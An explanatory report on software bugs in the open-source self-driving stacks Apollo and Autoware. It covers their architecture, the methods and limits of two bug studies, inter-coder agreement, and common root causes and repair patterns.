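# Software bugs in open-source self-driving systems: causes, symptoms and diagnosis

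## How a self-driving stack is built and what counts as a bug

A self-driving stack is the set of programs that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The two largest stacks with public source code are Apollo, which the Chinese technology company Baidu develops, and Autoware, which the non-profit Autoware Foundation maintains. Both aim at Level 4 automation, in which the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and no human has to stay ready to take over. Both projects keep their code and a history of its repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can see what went wrong and what the developers changed to fix it.

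Autoware began as an academic project of the computer scientist Shinpei Kato. His company, TIER IV, has led development since the first release in 2015, according to Pipeline, and the Autoware Foundation has overseen the project since 2018. The Foundation has more than 100 member companies, according to NATIX, a camera-data firm that joined in April 2026. The Foundation's *Open-source Physical AI* lists uses from robotaxis and city buses to forklifts and mining machines. The current version, Autoware 2.0, came out on 2 November 2026, according to the Foundation's *Newsroom*.

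Apollo's code has been public since July 2017. The current version, 11.0, is intended for package delivery, street sweeping, security patrols and campus shuttles, according to Baidu Apollo's *Release 11.0*. Yicai's *Apollo开放平台新版本发布会即将召开 最新开放式自动驾驶架构将全球首发* (2026) reports that Baidu is due to launch Apollo 12.0 and Apollo 11.0 Pro, a package for low-speed vehicles, on 14 December 2026. Baidu also runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that Baidu trains this fleet with Apollo World, a model that simulates road environments. Bug researchers have worked from the public repository, so their counts don't apply to the robotaxis.

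The public code runs in real cars. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) noted that developers could deploy Apollo directly on a Lincoln MKZ, that Baidu had production agreements with Volvo and Ford, and that the US Department of Transportation had chosen Autoware for a reference platform. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo on Hongqi electric cars that Baidu donated for research. With Apollo releases 6.0 to 9.0, however, Baidu warned that the models were for research only and discouraged commercial use.

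### From a laser pulse to the brakes

Both projects divide the work among modules, large parts of the stack that exchange messages. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the vehicle the stack is driving. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up a small cluster of points from the pedestrian's body.

Perception receives those points together with camera images and radar returns. Detection programs, many of them neural networks, locate the objects in the scene. A single detector can raise a false alarm, so stacks often run several side by side. Apollo, for example, has one pipeline for lidar and another for cameras. A fusion step then merges the results, for example with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each measurement by its uncertainty. Perception outputs a list of objects with their position, size and orientation,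 and the state of any traffic lights.

Localization estimates the car's position and motion. It takes satellite positioning data, acceleration and rotation readings from an inertial sensor, and the same lidar scan, and searches for the position at which the scan best fits a stored map. Other modules depend on this estimate. For example, perception measures the pedestrian's distance from the car, but the crosswalk has fixed coordinates on the map, so the system needs the car's estimated position to work out where the pedestrian is relative to the crosswalk.

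Prediction takes the detected objects and outputs their likely future paths. Neural networks commonly supply the probability of each path. Apollo has a separate prediction module. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* names seven components (sensing, map, localization, perception, planning, control and vehicle), none of which is prediction, so the label "prediction bug" fits Apollo's layout better.

Planning receives all of this plus a destination. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, mission planning picks a route, behaviour planning places a stop before the crosswalk, and motion planning computes the exact path and speed. Garcia and colleagues describe that computation as optimizing the trajectory for safety, speed and comfort while keeping it away from the pedestrian's predicted path, near the lane centre and smoothly curved. In Autoware the trajectory usually covers the next 10 seconds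 in steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 100 points, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. A separate validator checks the trajectory before control receives it. Planning also sends the turn-signal commands.

Control compares the trajectory with the car's measured motion and computes the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it. The CAN bus module (called the vehicle component in Autoware) converts these commands into the vehicle's format and sends them over the CAN bus, the network that connects a vehicle's electronic units. The module also passes the chassis state back to the stack.

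Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, compared the methods that the two projects use for these steps.

| Step | Autoware | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Satellite signals alone | Satellite signals plus corrections from reference stations |
| Matching lidar to the map | Normal distributions transform, which models the map as a set of bell curves | Image matching on a bird's-eye view of the scan, with a histogram filter |
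| Fusing position estimates | Extended Kalman filter | Error-state Kalman filter |
| Choosing a driving scenario | Computes lane driving and parking in parallel, then selects one | Selects one scenario, then runs its stages in order |
| Steering | Pure pursuit (aims at a point ahead on the path) or model predictive control (simulates the car's motion a short way ahead) | Linear quadratic regulator, which balances tracking error against steering effort |
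| Speed | PID controller, which corrects for the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change | PID controller |
| Steering and speed together | No combined controller | Model predictive control |

### Map, operator display and middleware

Several modules use a high-definition map, which holds lane boundaries, the positions of traffic signs and other fixed features. When Garcia and colleagues examined the code, one central component handled map queries in Apollo, while each Autoware module handled its own.

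The operator display, or human-machine interface, shows the state of the system and takes instructions. Apollo's developer tool for this is Dreamview, and release 9.0 introduced a new version, Dreamview Plus. In Autoware, an operator can approve a lane change or entry into an intersection before the car attempts it. Autoware's planning module also publishes the reason for the car's current behaviour, such as the obstacle causing a stop. A car can drive without a display, but bug counts still include display faults.

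Middleware carries messages between modules. One module publishes on a named channel, and every module that needs the data subscribes to that channel. Autoware uses ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which relies on a data exchange standard called DDS. DDS converts each message into bytes, splits large messages into packets and reassembles them at the other end. Since release 3.5, Apollo has used Baidu's own Cyber RT, in which the sender writes into a block of memory that the receiver reads directly.

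For messages the size of high-end sensor data, Jung and colleagues measured a delay of about 38 milliseconds with Fast DDS, a common implementation of the standard, and 1.7 microseconds with Cyber RT. For small messages, the Fast DDS delay was only about 0.15 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about half a metre in 38 milliseconds. Jung and colleagues ran Fast DDS over a connection type that minimizes lost messages, and other settings might narrow the gap. Shared memory can also corrupt messages, because without careful synchronization one module can read data while another is still writing it.

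### The closed loop

Each command moves the car, which changes what the sensors pick up next. Engineers call this a closed loop. It lets the stack continually correct small errors, but an early error can also show up later and elsewhere.

Suppose localization places the car 40 centimetres to the left of its true position. Control steers right to correct the apparent offset, and the car settles 40 centimetres to the right of the lane centre. A few seconds later it comes up behind a van at the right-hand kerb. The same localization error makes the van appear on the map to stick out into the lane, so planning stops the car. Passengers notice a needless stop. The error is in localization, and planning and control have both worked as their programmers intended.

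Cheng and colleagues argue that nobody can attribute a real car's behaviour on the road to a single module, since sensor input, the vehicle's response, the load on the onboard computer and the state of communication all affect it. A recording of a drive's messages and sensor data helps with inspection, but the recorded data do not respond to what the code does during replay. If a developer replays the drive through repaired code that brakes earlier, the sensor data still show the car braking late.

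### From ROS 1 to ROS 2

The name Autoware covers two generations of code. The older, Autoware.AI, ran on ROS 1, and its successor, Autoware.Auto, was redesigned for ROS 2. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.Auto*, developers also began reviewing each other's code and running automatic tests on every change. They redesigned the interfaces between modules and emphasized determinism, so that the same input gives the same output each time. Determinism helps with debugging because a failure that appears in only one replay out of ten is much harder to diagnose.

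The developers built the new line in stages. An early release contained a program that separates the ground from other lidar points, a lidar driver, and a few other perception components, but no planner or controller, according to Autoware's announcement at the time. In 2022 the developers moved their work to GitHub under the names Autoware Core and Autoware Universe, according to the Autoware Foundation.

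The bug studies cover only part of this history. Garcia and colleagues collected their 499 bugs up to mid-2019, so their Autoware bugs come from the ROS 1 generation. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) followed both projects to November 2023, so it also includes ROS 2 code. Neither study includes Apollo 10.0, Apollo 11.0 or Autoware 2.0.

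### Learned driving in the current releases

Both stacks have used neural networks in perception for years. An end-to-end model maps sensor data directly to a trajectory, without a hand-written planner.

Autoware 2.0 takes a step in that direction by letting users start it with the Diffusion Planner, a neural network that generates trajectories, instead of the default rule-based planner. The Diffusion Planner is not end-to-end, since it reads tracked objects, traffic-light states and the car's position from the conventional modules. The developers eventually want several planners to propose trajectories in parallel and a selector to reject the unsafe ones and rank the rest. They have written the selector, but version 2.0.0 does not launch it and runs only one planner at a time. The later steps, from learned perception to a single driving network, are still plans, according to Autoware's *Architecture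 roadmap*.

Autoware Universe includes a true end-to-end model that computes trajectories from six camera images, but the default launch files leave it out. The Foundation published another, AutoE2E, on 11 November 2026, outside the 2.0.0 release. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* acknowledges that a single network is hard to debug and validate because it has no separate traffic-light detector or lane detector whose output a person could inspect.

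The evidence is thinner for Apollo. Baidu listed a learned trajectory-planning model as early as release 6.0. *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* reports that Baidu designed version 10.0 around its Autonomous Driving Foundation Model. However, Baidu's feature list for that release includes new perception networks but no end-to-end driving model. The same is true of 11.0, where the "end-to-end" workflow Baidu advertises is a vehicle's working cycle, from preparation to parking at the depot.

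### Bugs, root causes and symptoms

The studies define a bug as a defect in code, configuration or documentation that developers recognized and fixed. Unlike everyday usage, this definition includes a wrong line in an installation guide and excludes a dangerous flaw that nobody has repaired.

The root cause is the mistake that developers must correct to remove the bug. The symptom is what a user or developer observes, or a test detects, when the bug takes effect. In the parked van example, the root cause might be a wrong sign in a coordinate conversion, the affected module is localization, and the symptom is a needless stop. In a real case from Autoware, the symptom a developer reported was that "the steering angle control becomes unstable" at the end of a route, and the fix was to the car's planned turning rate at the last waypoint.

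Garcia and colleagues sorted bugs into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms, and Chen and colleagues later added two root causes, one for syntax, naming and typing errors and one for software dependencies. Many symptoms could occur in any large program: a crash, a failure to compile, a garbled display. Eight groups directly concern the driving, and these are the driving symptoms:

- Lane position: the car drifts out of its lane or fails to merge properly.
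- Speed: it does not hold the planned speed, or cannot follow another vehicle at high speed.
- Traffic lights: it handles a signal wrongly.
- Stopping: it brakes suddenly for no reason, fails to stop in an emergency or parks outside the space.
- Turning: it turns at the wrong angle or misuses the turn signals.
- Trajectory: the stack produces wrong predicted paths or angles.
- Localization: the stack reports a wrong position, which may be visible on the car's map.
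- Obstacle handling: the stack misjudges an object it has detected, for instance its distance.

"Localization" thus refers to both a module and a symptom. A bug in the localization module can also show up as a crash or, as with the van, a bad stop.

A trained model can also fail without any bug in this sense. If a detector overlooks a person in a carnival costume because its training images contained nothing similar, every line of code may be correct, and the remedy is to retrain it with more data. The detector may also overlook that person because the program that feeds it swaps two colour channels, which is a bug that can be fixed in the code. None of the 12 specific root causes that Garcia and colleagues define covers poor training data; the thirteenth is a catch-all for rare cases. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. Baidu based the safety software of Apollo 10.0 on both ISO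 26262, which covers hazards from components that malfunction, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

This distinction is harder to see in a repository. Autoware's installer downloads each neural network at a fixed version, and release 2.0.0 uses version 5.0 of the Diffusion Planner. Users could therefore receive a better-trained planner through little more than a change of version number, with no corrected driving code for a researcher to find.

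## How researchers collect and label the bugs

A developer can propose a change to Apollo or Autoware by opening a pull request on GitHub. The pull request contains the code change, a description and a discussion, and the maintainers merge it if they accept the change. Merged pull requests that fix bugs are useful to researchers because they contain the faulty code, the correction and often the developers' reasons for it.

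Both main studies of Apollo and Autoware, one by Garcia and colleagues and the other by Chen and colleagues, draw on merged pull requests. Joshua Garcia and Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, worked on both, so the second study is not an independent check on the first.

### The 499 bugs of the 2020 study

Garcia and colleagues downloaded the history of both projects up to 15 July 2019, including 7,414 closed pull requests for Apollo and 1,318 for Autoware. Many pull requests add features or tidy up code, so the team had to pick out the ones that fix bugs. Developers can tag a pull request as a bug fix, but tagging habits differ between projects, so relying on tags alone could have introduced bias. The team therefore looked for pull requests with at least one of nine words in their tags or titles: fix, defect, error, bug, issue, mistake, incorrect, fault and flaw. The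 search produced 336 merged pull requests for Apollo and 430 for Autoware.

Two authors examined each bug separately. They read the code, the messages developers attached to their changes, and any linked issues (the reports and requests people post on GitHub). Each author then chose a root cause, a symptom and an affected component. They started with categories from earlier bug studies and created new labels when none fitted, a method called open coding. They then met to settle their differences. The team also discussed bugs with Apollo developers, but it did not publish how often the two authors had disagreed.

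The final count was 243 bugs in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, or 499 in total. This includes some duplicates, because the team counted each issue separately even when several led to the same pull request and had the same root cause, symptom and component. Without the duplicates, Autoware has 211 bugs. The paper has no corrected figure for Apollo.

Removing the duplicates could change the percentages considerably. Configuration mistakes account for 102 of the 256 Autoware entries, or 40%. Without the 45 duplicates, that share could be anywhere from 27%, if all of them were configuration mistakes, to 48%, if none were. The team released its dataset, so other researchers can check the actual figure.

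At least 312 of the 766 pull requests found by the keyword search are missing from the final count. The paper does not explain why, though many presumably contained a keyword without fixing a bug.

### The 1,331 fixes of the 2025 study

Chen and colleagues covered a longer period, up to 13 November 2023. They started with 15,099 merged pull requests, 9,708 from Apollo and 5,391 from Autoware. They added "repair" to the keywords and searched titles and descriptions instead of titles and tags.

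The researchers also kept only pull requests that changed a single file. A larger pull request may fix several bugs at once, which makes it hard to tell which change fixed which. During labelling, they removed 62 pull requests that were not real fixes or that repeated a fix from another branch, a parallel version of the code. That left 338 fixes in Apollo and 993 in Autoware.

Two co-authors who had contributed code to both projects labelled each fix. They recorded the root cause, the symptom, the module and algorithm involved, and the bug-fix pattern, a kind of repair that recurs across similar bugs. They described each pattern by the edit, such as a changed "if" statement, and by its purpose, such as better path planning. No suitable list of purposes existed for self-driving software, so two co-authors drafted one and the whole team revised it. The team then consulted other researchers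 and developers from both projects, and relabelled the fixes affected by this feedback.

The team could give one fix several symptom labels and several pattern labels. The 1,331 fixes have 2,473 symptom labels, nearly two each, so a percentage of symptom labels is not a percentage of bugs. Totals can also depend on how the team counts. The pattern "data flow correction", for example, occurs 364 times in the count by symptom and 330 times in the count by module, probably because the count by symptom includes a fix once for each of its symptoms.

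### Cohen's kappa

Two labellers can agree by luck, especially when one category is much more common than the others. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, imagine two people who sort items at random, each putting 10% in one category and 90% in the other. They would agree on about 82% of the items.

Cohen's kappa, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

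kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the labellers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben sort 100 bugs into "configuration" and "other":

| | Ben: configuration | Ben: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: configuration | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ana: other | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

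Ana and Ben agree on 15 + 75 = 90 of the 100 bugs, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each chose "configuration" for 20% of the bugs, so the chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. To get above 0.80 with the same 20/80 split, they would have to agree on at least 94 bugs.

Chen and colleagues report that their kappa stayed above 0.80 throughout the labelling, which is a good result. On a widely used scale, values from 0.81 upwards count as "almost perfect", and McHugh, whose 2012 guide to kappa the team cites, considers only values below 0.60 inadequate. The team calls its result "unanimous agreement", which is too strong because labellers can disagree on some bugs and still have a kappa above 0.80.

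It is also unclear what the team measured. Ordinary kappa requires each item to go into exactly one category, as Kirilenko and Stepchenkova point out, but Chen and colleagues allowed several. They may have treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question, but they do not explain this or report separate kappas for causes, symptoms and patterns. They also report only kappa, although McHugh advises researchers to publish the plain percentage of agreement as well, because kappa relies on doubtful assumptions about guessing and independence.

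Two labellers can also agree on a questionable label. In one Autoware bug, when the latest message from perception was too old, the program cleared the stored signals from an external source instead of the outdated ones from perception. The developers fixed it by correcting a variable name. Chen and colleagues labelled this repair "environmental adaptability", which they define as coping with conditions such as weather, lighting and road surfaces. "Data flow correction" seems to fit at least as well.

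### What the selection rules leave out

Both samples contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed in a pull request, so they miss bugs that developers fixed without one. Garcia and colleagues found more driving symptoms in Apollo than in Autoware, and acknowledged that this may be because Apollo's developers put more effort into finding and fixing such bugs. They justified using only merged pull requests by arguing that a merge confirms that the developers accepted the bug and its fix.

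*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025), a study of robot software, counted a bug, fixed or not, if the researchers could reproduce it or if the report contained videos or images that showed how. They collected 885 bugs this way. This rule biases the sample towards failures that are easy to repeat or film.

Keyword searches can also miss fixes. A fix titled "Brake earlier behind parked vans", for example, contains none of the nine keywords that Garcia and colleagues used. Their search matched about 33% of Autoware's closed pull requests but less than 5% of Apollo's. Autoware's developers may have devoted a larger share of their pull requests to fixes, but Apollo's developers may also have worded their titles differently. Neither Garcia and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report checking a sample of the pull requests without keywords, so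 the number of missed fixes is unknown. Chen and colleagues did address the opposite error by manually removing new features that developers had described as fixes.

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) instead started from 1,402 closed issues and pull requests that developers had labelled as bugs. The researchers then confirmed bugs by hand and excluded duplicates, unclear reports and bugs without an available fix. This should produce fewer false positives, but it depends on developers' labelling habits, which Garcia and colleagues did not want to rely on.

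The single-file rule probably removes many of the larger repairs. If a developer changes the format of a message, for example, both the module that sends it and the module that receives it may need new code. In the 2020 study, repairs of wrongly implemented algorithms averaged 104 lines, and a change of that size is more likely to spread over several files than a one-line correction is. Chen and colleagues do not report how many fixes they excluded. The number may be large, since the 2020 search found 336 candidates in two years of Apollo's history, while the 2025 study ended up with 338 fixes from more than six years.

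Still, there is a good argument for limiting the size of a change. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a project to find security weaknesses in Autoware, used later fixes to identify weak lines in an older version. It excluded any commit (a saved set of changes) that pointed to more than ten places in the code, as a presumed bulk clean-up. Only three commits exceeded the limit, but they contained 159 of the 220 places and would have dominated the sample.

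Of the 499 bugs in the 2020 study, 49 are documentation errors, 36 of them in Apollo. These errors belong in a study of maintenance work, but they don't change how the software drives the car. Excluding them raises the share of bugs with driving symptoms from 28% to 31%.

Neither team measured severity, so a typing error in an installation guide counts as much as a failure to brake. In their 2020 study, Garcia and colleagues used a safety and security category only where a report clearly identified such a problem, which happened five times, but they thought many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical too. Chen and colleagues suggest using symptoms as a guide to severity, and call a software crash clearly more severe than a display error. Symptoms are only a rough guide, however, because Garcia and colleagues found that reports of software crashes rarely mention whether the car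 would stall, stop responding or keep accelerating. Reproducing the bugs in a simulator would help to show what the car would do, but they left that for future work.

Both teams also defend their sample sizes by comparing them with those of bug studies in other fields. Garcia and colleagues cite studies of 175 to 555 bugs, and Chen and colleagues cite studies of 395 to 970. Both teams' samples are large enough to show which kinds of repair are common, but their size does not correct for fixes that the search could not find.

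### Why the two studies do not form a time series

The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how bugs changed over time. For example, faulty algorithms accounted for 28% of the bugs in the 2020 study and about two thirds of the fixes in the 2025 study, but this does not show that such mistakes became more common.

| | Garcia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
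| End of period | 15 July 2019 | 13 November 2023 |
| Keyword search | Tags and titles | Titles and descriptions |
| Size of change | Any number of files | One file |
| Apollo | 243 entries | 338 fixes |
| Autoware | 256 entries (211 distinct bugs) | 993 fixes |
| Root-cause categories | 13 | 15 |
| Symptoms | One per entry | Several per fix |
| Published agreement | None | Kappa above 80% |

The 2020 sample predates Autoware's rewrite for ROS 2, so the code itself was different. According to the Autoware Foundation's *How is Autoware Core/Universe different from Autoware.AI and Autoware.Auto?*, coding standards in the old version varied between packages and automatic tests covered little of the code. A change in Autoware's bugs could therefore come from the new code, the new working methods or the researchers' new rules, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

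Autoware's share of the samples grew from about half of the entries in 2020 to three quarters of the fixes in 2025, so combined percentages from the later study mostly describe Autoware. For example, improvements to path planning make up 27% of the repair patterns in Autoware, 9% in Apollo, and 23% in the two combined.

Apollo would suit a time series better because both teams followed it from July 2017. But the longer period includes the shorter one, so the same Apollo fix can appear in both samples. A proper comparison would apply the same rules to each year separately.

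The 2020 study counted 9,216 Apollo issues, while the 2025 study counted 3,532. The earlier count probably includes pull requests. Garcia and colleagues collected their data through GitHub's API, which treats every pull request as an issue, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*. If their 9,216 issues include the 7,414 closed pull requests, at most 1,802 are real issues. An increase from 1,802 to 3,532 in four years is plausible. This explanation is an inference, since neither team discusses the difference.

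The same subtraction leaves at most 996 real issues for Autoware in 2019, but Chen and colleagues counted only 559 in 2023. Kutuk writes in *Past, Present and the Future of Autoware* that the old and new versions were in separate GitHub organizations, so the later team may have counted only the new version's issues. The bug totals do not depend on these figures, since both teams selected their bugs from pull requests.

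## Coding mistakes and how they are fixed

Mistakes in the code caused 307 of the 499 bugs that Garcia and colleagues collected, or 62%. The others came from configuration files (136), documentation (49) and rarer causes (7). Code mistakes made up 69% of the bugs in Apollo but 54% in Autoware, where configuration errors were much more common.

### Kinds of coding mistake

Garcia and colleagues divided the code mistakes into ten root causes.

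| Root cause | The mistake | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | The logic of a procedure is wrong, and correcting just one of the mistakes below would not repair it | 74 | 65 | 139 |
| Wrong assignment | A variable gets the wrong value or the wrong starting value | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Wrong condition | The program tests for the wrong thing before it acts | 17 | 13 | 30 |
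| Wrong calculation | A formula or number is wrong | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Missing check | The program acts without a test that it needs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Memory | The program reserves or releases memory wrongly | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Data structure | A data format, pointer or type conversion is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Concurrency | Parts of the program that run at the same time get in each other's way | 2 | 4 | 6 |
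| External interface | The code misuses functions of another system or library | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Internal interface | The code misuses functions of another component of the stack | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Wrong algorithms account for 45% of the code mistakes, but the category is partly a catch-all. It can include a badly designed method for changing lanes as well as a sound method with several small coding errors.

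Wrong conditions are one of the smaller categories. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Apollo. Apollo's prediction module discards some possible paths of vehicles near the self-driving car, so that the car is not too cautious about neighbours that might change lanes. The condition tested only the distance, so the module also discarded paths on which the neighbour stayed in its lane. It then picked a wrong path for an almost stationary vehicle, and the car waited behind that vehicle instead of overtaking. The developers added a check for whether the path moved into the left or right lane.

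*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) gives an example of a missing check. AMCL, a program that estimates a robot's position, divides by one of its settings. It checked this setting at startup but not afterwards, so changing it to zero on a running robot caused a division by zero.

Calculation errors can involve units, rounding or number formats. ROBUST, a public collection of 221 bugs in robot software based on ROS, includes one that sometimes made a wheeled robot move in the opposite direction to its command. The software lost precision when it converted a decimal number to a short integer. Another bug in ROBUST used up about 15 megabytes of memory every second.

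Memory and concurrency mistakes together caused only 21 of the 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware. Garcia and colleagues infer from the small number of reports that such mistakes are rare. Concurrency bugs may be undercounted, however, because they often appear only when two operations run in a particular order, so a developer may fail to reproduce one and never fix it. Concurrency faults occur in 9% of the ROBUST bugs, compared with 1% of those in Apollo and Autoware. Part of the difference may be because the ROBUST team also counted bad timing and programs that did not respond to a signal to stop.

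Chen and colleagues added two root causes in 2025. One, software dependencies, belongs with configuration. The other covers syntax, naming and typing errors, and it overlaps with the older categories, since a mistyped variable name can also produce a wrong assignment.

Algorithm-related fixes were again the largest group in 2025, but their exact number is uncertain because Chen and colleagues report 887 in their main text and 877 in the summary of the same finding. They also allowed one bug to count in several categories, so a share calculated from either number would be unreliable.

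### How long the repairs are

In the 2020 study, fixing a wrong algorithm changed 104 lines on average. Fixes for wrong assignments, wrong conditions, wrong calculations and missing checks usually changed 20 lines or fewer. Those four causes account for 126 bugs, or 25% of the total.

Long repairs were much harder than short ones for the automatic repair tools of the time. Many of these tools worked by trial and error, making a small change to a suspicious line and running the project's tests. If a tool has 50 possible edits for each of 1,000 lines, it can try all 50,000 single edits, but there are about 1.25 billion pairs of edits, and a repair of 104 lines has far too many combinations to try. Garcia and colleagues expected existing tools to handle many of the short repairs. To fix wrong algorithms, they thought tools would need knowledge about driving and the ability to change many lines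 at once.

The 25% is a rough estimate of the share of bugs with short repairs. It counts all the bugs in four categories, and some of those bugs may have needed long repairs. Many wrong algorithms may also have needed only short repairs, because a few very long ones can raise an average considerably. For example, nine repairs of 15 lines and one of 905 lines also average 104. Garcia and colleagues do not give a median, which would show how long a typical repair was.

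In ROBUST, more than half of the fixes changed 12 lines or fewer, and three quarters changed 50 or fewer. These line counts are upper limits, because developers sometimes tidied up other code in the same change.

Even a small fix can be hard to find. Apollo's developers corrected the overtaking bug by extending one condition in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code.

### Bug-fix patterns

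Chen and colleagues sorted bug-fix patterns by the form of the edit and by its purpose. In one fix, for example, developers moved a call to the function overwriteStopPoint and gave it different inputs. The form of this edit is a changed method call, and its purpose was to make the car's planned stopping point more accurate.

The researchers found 15 patterns of form and 27 of purpose. The table shows the five most common forms and some of the purposes, each as a percentage of the labels in its group.

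| Pattern | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Form of the edit* | | | |
| Method call | 26.9% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| If-statement | 13.6% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Assignment | 15.6% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Local variable | 9.5% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Return value | 4.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| *Purpose of the edit* | | | |
| Data flow correction | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Module integration | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
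| State management | 3.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Error handling | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

A method call is an instruction to run another piece of code, usually with some inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude from the 23.9% figure that such calls are particularly hard to get right. This evidence is weak because method calls are very common in this kind of code. If a quarter of all lines contained one, developers would change many of them even if calls were no more error-prone than other code. The researchers do not report how common calls are in code that needed no fixes.

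The 18.3% for if-statements includes conditions that developers added, changed or removed. In a separate count of more specific repairs, developers added a condition 147 times and changed an existing one 123 times. They seem to have missed a case at least as often as they wrote a faulty condition.

Data flow corrections change how data pass through the program. For example, a function may calculate a new speed limit for a construction zone, but the program passes the old limit to the next function. The car will then drive too fast, even if both functions are correct.

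State management means keeping track of what the car is doing. For example, if the planner records that the car has stopped for a red light and doesn't delete this record when the light turns green, the car stays where it is, even though perception has reported the green light correctly. Chen and colleagues found state management repairs most often in bugs that affected stopping and parking, obstacles, and lane position. These situations often require the car to switch modes, such as from forward to reverse.

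The percentages for purpose understate the share of bugs each pattern affects. Chen and colleagues counted 330 data flow corrections across all modules. If these make up 13.6% of the labels, there are about 2,400 labels for the 1,331 fixes, and data flow corrections could occur in as many as a quarter of the fixes.

### Faults between modules

Some bugs arise because two modules don't fit together, even if each would work with a different partner. ROBUST contains several real examples:

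- A program sent the positions of a robot's joints without a timestamp. The programs that received the message took it for old data and ignored it.
- A bridge between ROS and a drone's autopilot failed to rotate coordinates correctly when it passed them on. The two sides used different coordinate systems.
- A program sent or expected messages under the wrong channel name. ROS matches channels by name while the system is running, so the compiler cannot catch a misspelling. The receiver simply waits for messages that never come.

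Module integration accounts for 12.4% of the repair purposes in Apollo but only 4.6% in Autoware. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because Apollo connects to a wide range of hardware and software. Part of the gap arises because path planning makes up a large share of Autoware's repairs, which lowers every other share. Without the path-planning repairs, module integration would account for 13.7% in Apollo and 6.3% in Autoware, so Apollo's share would still be about twice as high.

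Both figures are probably too low, because the study's single-file rule excluded repairs that changed code in both modules. The same rule would have excluded the 36% of ROBUST fixes that changed more than one file, though the share could be different in Apollo and Autoware.

The 2020 study had no such rule, yet it attributed only five bugs to the misuse of an internal interface. That category is narrower because it covers mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order, while a mismatch in units could count as a wrong calculation.

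### What a fix reveals about its cause

Researchers who label old bugs usually have to infer the mistake from the fix. This works well when the fix is small and clear. In the overtaking bug, for example, the added check for a lane change shows which paths the old code wrongly discarded.

Inferring a bug's cause from its fix is less reliable when developers repair the place where the problem became visible. Suppose perception reports a cyclist with a width of zero, and the planner crashes when it divides by that width. A developer adds a check that makes the planner skip objects with zero width. This stops the crash, but the planner now ignores the cyclist. A researcher looking at the fix would reasonably record the cause as a missing check in planning, even though the wrong width came from perception.

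The 2020 study attributed 20 bugs to missing checks and 30 to wrong conditions, but in the 2025 study developers added conditions more often than they changed them. Developers may also add conditions to repair other kinds of mistake, which could explain the difference. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A repair can also fix only part of the cause. Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, tested this by putting known faults into the navigation software of a simulated robot. In one example, he reduced how strongly the robot steers back towards its route from 2.0 to 0.2 and removed a limit that slows the robot while it turns.

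| Faults in the software | Failed test drives, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Weak steering | 6 |
| Missing speed limit | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, restored the steering value but not the speed limit. The robot then passed every test drive. Anyone who studied this repair later would find one wrong number and have no reason to suspect a second fault. The missing limit could cause trouble again if another change made the steering sluggish.

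### How driving software compares with other robot software

ROBUST helps show which of these mistakes are specific to driving. It covers seven systems: a small wheeled robot, its mobile base, a service robot, software for two makes of industrial robot arm, the drone bridge, and a library that converts between coordinate systems. The bugs date from 2010 to 2018, so they come from the first generation of ROS, like the Autoware bugs in the 2020 study.

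Two researchers labelled each bug independently, and the team of five discussed disagreements. They recreated the faulty version of each program with the old libraries it needed, so that others can run it. Afterwards they relabelled 30 bugs as a check and found a wrong or missing label in six. Most of these bugs had several labels, and 97% of the individual labels were correct. Neither driving study reports such a check.

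| Cause in ROBUST | Bugs, out of 221 |
|---|---|
| General programming mistakes | 123 |
| Building, installing and assembling the software | 77 |
| Changes in other software or hardware | 37 |
| Settings used while the robot runs | 28 |
| Concurrency | 20 |
| Wrong model of the robot or its surroundings | 20 |
| Interaction with the computer or its devices | 8 |

The numbers add up to more than 221 because a bug can have several causes. More than half of the bugs involve mistakes that could happen in any program, such as a wrong operator or a copied line that nobody adapted. Far fewer involve problems specific to robots, such as a wrong weight for a robot arm or a mix-up between degrees and radians.

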